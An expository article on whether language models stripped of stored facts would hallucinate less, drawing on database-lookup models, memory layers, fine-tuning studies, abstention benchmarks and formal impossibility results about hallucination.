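Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (*KARLA*, June 2026) took already trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and taught them to query YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. They trained the models on about 37,000 paragraphs that GPT-5 mini had written from the database. The loss leaves out the values the database returns, but Qwen3 had already learned its facts in pretraining, and the extra training did not remove them. With an empty database, the largest KARLA model answered 27.2% of PopQA questions, compared with 27.3% for the original model. Crespin and colleagues want the model to keep this knowledge, so they made a tenth of the lookups fail during training to teach it to fall back on its memory.

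KARLA provides strong evidence that a small model can be enough when the facts come from a database. With the database, the smallest model answered 78.6% of PopQA questions and the largest answered 80.6%. These scores are not comparable with Co-LMLM's, because the questions used exact Wikipedia titles, which makes the right entry easier to find.

Another test shows that a lookup can override the facts stored in a model. Crespin and colleagues replaced the properties of 400 entities with those of other entities, so that Paris, for example, might get London's population and area. KARLA gave the new answer 96% of the time. A model that received the same facts in its input gave it 87% of the time. That model's rate was only 78% for the most famous quarter of the entities, whose original properties it had presumably memorized best.

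Crespin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retrieval can't simply replace stored knowledge, since a model needs enough of it to generate a sensible query. A city obviously has a population to look up, but it is less clear what to look up about 9-hydroxyrisperidone. KARLA deals with this by adding a short description of each entity to the prompt. Without the descriptions, the smallest model's PopQA score fell from 78.6% to 56.0%. This drop supports the premise that a model needs some knowledge to choose what to look up, but it also shows that part of this knowledge can come from the database.

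### Memory layers

A memory layer resembles a database but is part of the network. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed at Meta, in which a layer contains millions of keys and values and the model reads only the few that best match its current state. The keys and values are weights learned in training, so the facts move to another part of the weights, and the model can hold more of them. Adding about a billion such parameters to a model with 373 million raised its TriviaQA score from 17.7 to 28.1. Unlike in Co-LMLM's store, nobody can read or correct an individual fact in such a layer.

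*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar table, called Engram. The model uses the last few tokens to look up an entry, and can reduce the entry's influence if it doesn't fit the context. In a model with 27 billion parameters, replacing some of the ordinary weights with this table raised the score on a broad test of knowledge by 3.4 points and on a test of general reasoning by 5.0. Cheng and colleagues found that the early layers no longer had to piece together familiar names and phrases, which left more of the network for reasoning.

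This fits Karpathy's suspicion that memorising takes up capacity that a model could use for thinking. But Engram frees that capacity by moving the memorised material to a part of the weights that takes less compute to use, without removing any of it. The design is already used outside research models. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables in two of its layers.

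## Whether a model without facts would stop making things up

Taking facts out of a model's weights leaves gaps, and the model still has to do something when a question falls into one. Suppose a user asks a model without facts when the painter Stefan Gierowski was born. It could respond in three ways:

- It could invent a date, such as 3 March 1931.
- It could abstain and say that it doesn't know.
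- It could look the date up and answer 21 May 1925.

Collado-Montañez and colleagues hope that a model without facts would hallucinate less. It would do so only if it avoided the first response, and lacking facts doesn't by itself ensure that.

### Why next-word training favours invention

A model can learn that "was born on" comes before a date without learning anyone's date of birth. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 biographies in its training text continue the phrase with a date and one continues it with "an unknown date". If the model can't tell which biography is the exception, its loss is lowest when its probabilities match these frequencies, with 0.001 on "an unknown date" and the rest spread over possible dates.

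A more cautious model would have a higher loss overall. If it gave "an unknown date" a probability of 0.5, its loss would fall by about 6.2 on the one biography that uses that phrase but rise by about 0.69 on each of the other 999. Pretraining would therefore push it back towards naming a date.

A model without facts can be perfectly calibrated. If it gives each of the 365 days of the year the same probability, about 0.3%, each day turns out to be right about that often. But to write a sentence that states a date, it has to pick one day, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The sentence looks the same as one containing a memorised date, so the reader can't see how uncertain the model was.

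With its lookups blocked, Co-LMLM still wrote biographies, and most of the claims in them were unsupported.

### The advantage of knowing nothing

Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can recognize its limits more easily than a larger one. Given a question in Māori, for example, a model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

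The same reasoning seems to favour a model without facts. It could follow a single rule, to state a specific detail only if it appears in the input. If a model has learned half of all birthdays, this rule would stop it from stating them from memory, so it needs to estimate its confidence separately for each person.

But the example makes the problem look easier than it is. A model that can't read Māori has a clear sign that it should decline. The question about Gierowski is in plain English, and a fluent model fully understands it. The model has to decline because the question asks for a fact, so it must recognise which sentences assert facts.

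That takes some skill, though no knowledge of particular people. If a user wants a short story about a painter, the model can invent any birthday. If the user writes that Anna was born in 1990 and her brother three years later, the model should work out the brother's year of birth. If the user wants a speech for a grandfather's ninetieth birthday, the model might add a line about the song everyone was dancing to the year he turned twenty, which is a factual claim even though the user didn't ask a factual question.

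The rule also fits Karpathy's cognitive core less well than it fits a model with no facts. The core would keep a basic curriculum, so it would have learned some capitals well and others only partly, which corresponds to knowing some Māori in the example.

### How a familiar name leads to invention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that raises the risk of the model making things up about subjects it only partly knows. They identified features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features strengthen or weaken one another. One group of features makes the model say that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, but features for familiar people and subjects suppress them.

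When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the features that suppress the refusal. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responds that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

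The mechanism fails when a name is familiar to the model but the model lacks the answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar subjects, which was apparently enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

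This account is incomplete. The researchers often had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not stop the model from answering the question about Jordan.

Tests of other models show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from 350 short questions in the HalluHard benchmark. Models tended to abstain when the subject was invented but hallucinated far more about real, obscure subjects, such as rarely cited papers. The researchers attribute this to models seeing fragments of information about such subjects in training, which are enough to trigger an answer but not to get it right.

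To a model without facts, every name would be as unfamiliar as Batkin's, so nothing would suppress the refusal. This is good evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument, but only if the model has already learned to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned this in post-training. When the researchers had the same model continue a text outside the format of a conversation with an assistant, it wrote that Michael Batkin plays pickleball.

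### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training can also do the opposite and teach a model to guess. Fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, rewards a model for reproducing those answers, including any facts in them that it never learned, and stating such a fact is in effect guessing.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. Models learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than those that matched what they already knew. As the models learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

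The two main explanations for why fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucination are that it teaches a model to guess and that it damages the facts already in the model's weights. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found strong evidence of damage (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

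Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes as names. Learning a million of these facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were codes. If the model had just learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the original drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2.

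A model with no stored facts would have none for fine-tuning to damage, so it would avoid this kind of error. But Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore don't show whether fine-tuning also teaches models to guess when asked about things they never knew. Every factual question put to a model without facts would be of that kind.

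Some evidence suggests that a model without facts could still make things up. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses that accompanied unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses stated facts confidently, the model will confidently state something that looks like a fact.

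This makes ordinary fine-tuning data especially unsuitable for a model without facts. A normal model already knows most of the facts in the examples. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a 4-billion-parameter model knew 79% of the claims in its fine-tuning data that depended on knowledge. A model without facts would know almost none of them, so nearly every factual example would train it to guess.

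Becker and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each claim in the training answers, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The other model then rewrote the training answers without the claims that failed this test, and could replace an answer with a refusal if too little was left. The table shows how the fine-tuned models responded when asked for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

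| | Original training answers | Rewritten training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined | 4 | 252 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Supported share of claims | 36% | 56% |

Training on the rewritten data cut the model's unsupported claims by more than three quarters, but it also cut the supported ones by half. The model mostly declined to write about people on whom the other version had hallucinated. In the biographies it did write, it still made roughly ten supported claims per person, while unsupported claims fell from eighteen to eight.

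A model seems to need examples of refusals to learn to refuse. Becker and colleagues also tried a method that only deletes claims from the training answers if the base model gives them a low probability. This raised the share of supported claims to 45%, but the model declined only three of the 500 biography requests.

### Small models that guess and small models that decline

If knowing less made it easy for a model to decline to answer, small models would decline more often than large ones. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult questions on 42 topics. It reports accuracy separately from a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially.

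On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model LFM3-1.7B has one of the three lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two small models that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September on an earlier, easier set of questions. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The other figures are calculated from it.

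| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 16% | 69% | 15% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5 9B both lack most of the answers, but MiniCPM5-2B usually declines while Qwen3.5 9B usually guesses. MiniCPM5-2B also has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, yet an answer from Fable 5.2 is far more trustworthy, because MiniCPM5-2B is wrong more than two thirds of the time when it does answer. Even with frequent declining, it is bad at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

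Comparisons within a family of models don't show a consistent effect of size either. MiniCPM5-1B had a net score of −1, while the larger MiniCPM5-2B had −12. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the smaller model's score to declining most questions, and notes that other models below 2 billion parameters typically guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both had rates of 48%.

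The order was reversed on HalluHard, which uses conversations about subjects such as law and medicine. Without web search, Haiku hallucinated in 79.5% of cases, Sonnet in 65.6% and Opus in 60%. A likely reason is that these conversations call for detailed answers. A model can decline a short question with one decision, but once it starts a detailed answer it needs facts to complete it, and it has to decide whether to make each claim.

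Developers can also change how often a model abstains without much changing its size. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differed far more in how often they abstained than in how often they were right.

### When a lookup finds nothing

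A model without facts would be useless for answering factual questions if it always abstained, so it needs a source to consult. Deciding when to look something up is easier for this model than for an ordinary one, because it can search every time. An ordinary model has to estimate whether its memory is good enough.

A model can still make things up when it writes a search query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a request about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the term might make up the phrase "Multi Client Persistence" and search for that. The search could then return a real page about the wrong thing.

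When a search finds nothing, the model must again either invent an answer or abstain, and current designs don't train it to abstain at that point. Co-LMLM and KARLA both generate text from their weights instead, which is sensible for KARLA because it kept the facts it learned in pretraining. A model without facts has no such memory to fall back on, so its training would have to teach it to say "I don't know" when a lookup fails.

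## What a system that never errs has to give up

A program that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Several papers present proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but each proof applies only to systems that do something this program doesn't, such as answer every question. The proofs therefore show what a system has to give up to avoid ever being wrong.

### Programs that make no errors

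Kalai and colleagues describe two other programs that make no errors. One repeats random passages from a collection of error-free text, so it can answer a question only by luck. The other combines a database with a calculator. It has stored answers to a list of questions, such as what gold's chemical symbol is. It also works out sums such as 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

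The program with the database is a counterexample to the claim that every useful system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, where next-word training leads to them for statistical reasons.

This program is reliable because it is narrow. If a user asks "What do chemists write for gold?" and that wording isn't on the list, the program abstains. Its developers could add a language model that matches free-form questions to entries, but the model might choose the wrong entry, as Co-LMLM did when it looked up the film *The Photo* and retrieved a description of a magazine. The developers also have to update answers that change over time, such as the name of a country's prime minister.

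### An error for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude the opposite about models that must answer every question. They represent the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for each input, and they count a model as hallucinating if its output differs from the correct one on even one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small version needs only three models and three questions whose answers are whole numbers:

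| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's answer | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model B's answer | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Model C's answer | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal. Model A answers 4 to question 1, so the correct answer is 5. Model B answers 2 to question 2, so the correct answer is 3. Model C answers 9 to question 3, so the correct answer is 10. Every model is wrong at least once, including model C, which got the first two questions right.

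The same recipe works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. One such list contains every model that today's designs could produce, at every stage of training. The correct answers are computable, because the answer to question 500, for example, can be found by running model 500 on it and adding one to the result. Xu and colleagues also make each correct answer differ from the answers of all earlier models, so every model makes infinitely many errors. The small table already has this pattern, since model A is wrong from question 1 onwards and model B from question 2.

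The argument's weakness is that it defines the truth only after the models are specified. The capital of France doesn't depend on what any model answers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an error about it. Xu and colleagues argue that a model which answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some possible world. But a calculator would also be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 made 12, and nobody distrusts calculators for that reason.

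The argument is more convincing when no program can compute the truth. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A system that has to answer yes or no to every such question must therefore get some of them wrong, even though the correct answers weren't chosen to contradict it. Other problems are computable but take too long, such as Xu and colleagues' example of listing every string of a given length that uses only two characters. For strings of 100 characters, the list has more than 10³⁰ entries.

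Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say their theorem for models in general doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, likewise present retrieval as one of two ways around their own proof that hallucination is inevitable.

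### What abstention can achieve

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". A system is sound if all its yes and no answers are right. It covers a set of questions if it answers yes or no to all of them. Imamura asks how much a sound system can cover.

Imamura's example from mathematical logic starts with a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic with addition and multiplication. The axioms prove some sentences and refute others by proving their negations. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that they also leave some sentences undecided. Suppose we want a system that answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and may abstain on the rest.

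A program can go through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that proves or disproves the sentence. But if the axioms leave the sentence undecided, the search never ends, so the program never abstains. A time limit would end the search, but the program would then miss sentences whose shortest proof takes longer to find.

No other program can do it either. Suppose a program D always finishes, answers "yes" to every provable sentence, and answers "no" to every refutable one. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence G that means "D does not answer 'yes' to G".

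- If D answers "yes", the axioms can confirm this by following D's calculation step by step. They therefore refute G, and D should have answered "no".
- If D answers "no" or abstains, the axioms can confirm that too. They therefore prove G, and D should have answered "yes".

D fails in both cases, so it can't exist. Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences computably inseparable, because no program that always finishes can sort sentences into two groups with all the provable ones in one group and all the refutable ones in the other. A sound system that covered both sets would do this, with the sentences that get a "yes" in one group and all the others in the second. Imamura's theorem is that no computable system can be sound, always finish, and cover both sets of an inseparable pair. Imamura presents this as an immediate consequence of classical results, not a new discovery about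 computation.

A program that may run forever instead of abstaining can use the search described above to cover all the provable and refutable sentences. But the user would never know whether to keep waiting, and Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even letting the program run forever isn't enough.

The theorem doesn't apply to some parts of mathematics. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, meaning an algorithm can determine whether each sentence in it is true. The elementary theory of the real numbers is also decidable. Decidability doesn't make either one easy, though. Xu and colleagues point out that the time needed to decide a sentence in addition-only arithmetic grows doubly exponentially with the sentence's length.

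Even in ordinary arithmetic, the theorem rules out only complete coverage. A program that searches for a proof for an hour and abstains if it finds none is sound, and a longer search covers more sentences. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a system that is never wrong when it answers.

### When infinitely many errors hardly matter

Diagonalisation works only if there are infinitely many questions. If the set is finite, a program can in principle answer every question correctly by storing the answers in a table. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10²⁹⁵ strings of 200 characters, and nobody could store a table of that size.

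Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability, a reply that works for infinite sets too. They still accept the negative result, and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every possible model makes infinitely many errors. To see how such errors can be rare, suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but a user sees one only about once in a million questions.

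They prove that training can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and however often users ask each question. The theorem assumes that every training example is correct and comes from the same distribution as the users' questions. To know in advance how many examples are enough, developers also need some information about how long the questions tend to be.

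The proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't seen. With enough data, unseen questions become rare, but the amount needed is enormous. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 200 trillion strings of ten characters, and each further character multiplies that number by 27. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case every other method also needs an exponentially growing amount of data. A model can do better only by exploiting regularities in language, which they deliberately don't assume in their proof.

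This is a good reply to anyone who blames diagonalisation for the errors of today's chatbots. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that those errors must come from the data or the algorithm. But the theorem shows only that errors can be rare, not that they never happen. Rote Memorizer also doesn't show how a model could reliably answer questions that its training data didn't contain.

### Learning to produce only valid text

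Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a system that must produce something new at every step and cannot abstain. In their game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true statements of some kind. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the algorithm knows, then reveals its strings one at a time so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the opponent hasn't revealed. The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it outputs belongs to the secret language. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are right and sees no examples of invalid strings.

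The mathematician Mark Gold proved in 1967 that an algorithm in this position often can't work out which language the opponent picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that it can still always learn to produce valid strings if the list of languages is countable, meaning that the languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. For example, the secret language might be one of two, where the first contains all strings and the second contains only strings of even length. If the opponent has revealed a thousand strings, all of even length, either language could be the secret one. The algorithm can still produce a valid string, because any new string of even length belongs to both languages.

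*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that an algorithm can fail permanently if it picks the first language on the list that fits the examples and produces strings from it. If a language that is too large comes early in the list, every example fits it, so the algorithm never moves to a later one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by looking for smaller languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it as keeping a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and outputting a string from the smallest it has reached. At each step, it may look one place further down the list.

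In this example, the "strings" are numbers and the secret language is the multiples of 4. The languages on the list are, in order, all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8, and so on.

| Step | Number revealed | Smallest language that fits so far | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | All positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | Multiples of 2 | 2 | No |
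| 3 | 40 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 56 | Multiples of 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 5 | 12 | Multiples of 4 | 20 | Yes |

At step 4, the algorithm chooses a language that is too small, but its outputs are still valid because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4. Once the secret language is in the chain, every later language in the chain is a subset of it, so all further outputs are valid.

This result is weaker than a guarantee against hallucination. The algorithm makes errors at first and cannot determine when it has made its last one. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is always enough to end the errors, but for an infinite list there may be no such number. The algorithm can also choose what to say, whereas a chatbot has to respond to a user. Kleinberg and Mullainathan do extend the result to a version in which the opponent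 sets prompts. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues adapt the game to study whether a program can detect another model's hallucinations.

### The cost in variety

The algorithm avoids errors by choosing small languages, so it can end up producing only a narrow range of valid strings. Suppose the secret language is the set of all positive whole numbers, and the list also contains many smaller sets, such as the powers of two together with all the numbers up to 10, the powers of two together with all the numbers up to 11, and so on. The opponent has revealed the numbers up to 10 and many powers of two.

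The only unrevealed members of the smallest set that fits these examples are further powers of two, so the algorithm outputs one of those. When the opponent reveals 11, the algorithm moves to the next set and again has only powers of two left to choose from. Its outputs are all valid, but they never include 12 or 13. Researchers call this mode collapse. A chatbot with the same problem might avoid errors by repeating a few safe remarks.

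*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss is necessary. According to Kalai and colleagues, later work showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or leave out some valid ones. Intuitively, an algorithm that produced all the valid strings and no others would in effect have identified the language, which Gold showed is impossible in general.

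The size of the loss depends on how variety is measured. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Wei, who put the strings of the secret language in a fixed order and measured what share of them the algorithm eventually produces. They found an algorithm that, for every countable list of possible languages, produces at least half of the strings and makes only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent takes turns with it and can reveal the other half first.

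"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues add deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), so a string counts only if the algorithm produces it early enough. For example, the 1,000th string in the order might have to appear by step 100,000. They prove that for some lists of languages, an algorithm that must eventually stop making errors can't guarantee to produce any positive share of the strings on time, however generous the deadlines are.

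The example with the powers of two shows how the opponent wins. After revealing the numbers up to 10, the opponent reveals only powers of two for a very long time. The secret language might be the smaller set, so an algorithm that must stop making errors has to restrict itself to powers of two. The opponent reveals 11 only after the algorithm has done so and the deadlines for nearly all of the first million numbers have passed. The opponent can then do this again with an even longer wait. The algorithm may catch up in between, but its share of strings produced on time keeps falling back towards zero.

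Allowing occasional errors solves this problem. If the algorithm may sometimes try a number such as 12 without first establishing that it is valid, it can again produce half of the strings on time, even if its error rate shrinks towards zero. This doesn't work if the deadlines are only proportional to a string's position in the order, such as 100 times the position; they must grow faster than that. If the deadline is the square of the position, for example, the error rate has to shrink more slowly than one over the square root of the number of steps.

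Ganju and colleagues thus give a reason, unrelated to poor training, to tolerate a few errors. An algorithm that explores the full range of valid outputs in reasonable time has to risk some errors. This matters more for a model that suggests hypotheses or writes stories than for one that looks up drug doses, which doesn't need to give a wide variety of answers.

Panigrahi and colleagues let an algorithm keep making errors forever, as long as they make up only a limited share of its steps. This doesn't make any more countable lists of languages learnable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already handles them all. But some uncountable collections become learnable if the algorithm may make infinitely many errors, even if their share must shrink to zero. For every error rate above zero, there is a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but not at any lower one.

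For other collections, the opponent can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a valid string. Suppose, for example, that there are infinitely many people, the valid strings state their birthdays, and every combination of dates is possible. Seeing some people's birthdays doesn't help the algorithm guess anyone else's, so whatever date it guesses for a new person, the opponent can choose a different one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result therefore doesn't extend to arbitrary facts of this kind. A chatbot could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but the game doesn't allow that.

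### Karpowicz's four conditions

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit inside the model. The paper treats the parts of a model, such as the attention heads that pick out relevant words, as bidders in an auction. Each part has some knowledge and competes to influence the answer. Karpowicz sets out four conditions that an ideal answer should meet:

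| Condition | What it requires | What dropping it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Each part does best by accurately reporting what it knows | Parts may misreport their knowledge, which can lead to false answers |
| Conservation of information | The parts' contributions, counted as payments to and from one another, add up to zero | The combined answer may be more confident than the parts |
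| Participation | No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part | The model may ignore something it knows |
| Optimality | The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports | The model may give a weaker answer |

The paper's main theorem has become conditional since the first version. The four conditions now can't all hold when the parts contest a relevant fact that they all have. The proof adapts a theorem about auctions by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, which shows that a system of payments can't in general make bidders honest, produce the best outcome and balance its budget all at once.

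A designer who wants to avoid false statements could most easily drop conservation, because breaking it doesn't make an answer false. Suppose two parts of a model each put the probability of "yes" at 80%. A transformer, the usual design for language models, adds the scores behind these probabilities, and the total corresponds to about 94%. If the starting odds are even, 94% is correct when the two parts have independent evidence but too high when they rely on the same evidence. The increase in confidence doesn't show whether the evidence is independent.

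Karpowicz accepts much of this, stating that the theorem doesn't prove any output false and that dividing the model into parts differently changes the measured excess of confidence but not the model's answers. Karpowicz also calls conservation "the wrong lever for safety", because another theorem in the paper shows that useful reasoning always violates strict conservation.

Dropping optimality is also reasonable, since it means accepting more cautious answers. In the paper's example, a user asks how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks were about a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could describe the subject of the talks and state that it has no information about how they ended. Karpowicz counts the honest reply as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying. But that reply contains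 no falsehood and leaves out none of the information the model has, so the example is weak evidence that hallucination is unavoidable.

### What each theorem assumes

The table lists the premises that produce each negative result and the ways in which a system can avoid it.

| Negative result | Premises | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model is wrong somewhere (Xu and colleagues) | The model must answer every question, and the truth can be any computable function | Abstention, a finite set of questions, or an outside source of facts |
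| No sound system covers every provable and refutable sentence (Imamura) | The system is computable and always finishes, and the axioms include ordinary arithmetic | Abstaining on some sentences that have a proof or refutation, or keeping to a decidable theory |
| A generator that stops making errors loses variety (Kalai and colleagues' summary) | It learns only from valid examples and must go beyond them | Accepting part of the valid range, which can be as much as half |
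| A generator that stops making errors can't guarantee variety on time (Ganju and colleagues) | Each string has a deadline, and errors must end after finitely many steps | Removing the deadlines, or allowing ever rarer errors with deadlines that grow fast enough |
| Some collections require a minimum error rate (Panigrahi and colleagues) | The collection is too large to number, and the generator must output something at every step | A countable list of languages, or a system that may abstain |
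| Four ideal conditions can't all hold (Karpowicz) | Parts of the model contest a fact that they all have | Dropping a condition, or a question on which the parts don't compete |

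## Why next-word training produces false statements

A database with a calculator attached can avoid all errors, but developers build chatbots by training a model to predict text and then letting it write. Predicting well and writing truthfully are different goals. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But a model that uses the same predictions to write whole sentences about strangers' lunches will nearly always write something false, because it has no information about what they ate.

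Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must produce some kinds of false statements at a certain rate, even if all its training text is true. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and may abstain.

### Using a language model to spot errors

The newer proof starts from a different task, which Kalai and colleagues call "is it valid?". A classifier has to label each text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely.

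Any language model can be used as such a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible texts that are errors, and as an error otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each error would have if a program chose among the errors uniformly at random.

Suppose the only question is when Mia Holdner's birthday is. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the threshold is 1/364. A model that has learned the date gives it nearly all the probability, and the classifier accepts that date and rejects the others. A model with no information about her gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It correctly rejects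 all the random errors but also rejects all the true statements, so it gets half of the test wrong, which is no better than chance.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper connects this test to what the model writes:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

The generation error is the probability that the model writes an error. The ratio |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training source.

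For the model that knows nothing about Mia Holdner, the classification error is 0.5 and δ is zero, because no text is above the threshold. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, on the model's error rate. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

The classifier can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text, and the proof deals with each case separately.

- **Accepted errors.** Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). If the classifier accepts it, the language model must write it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
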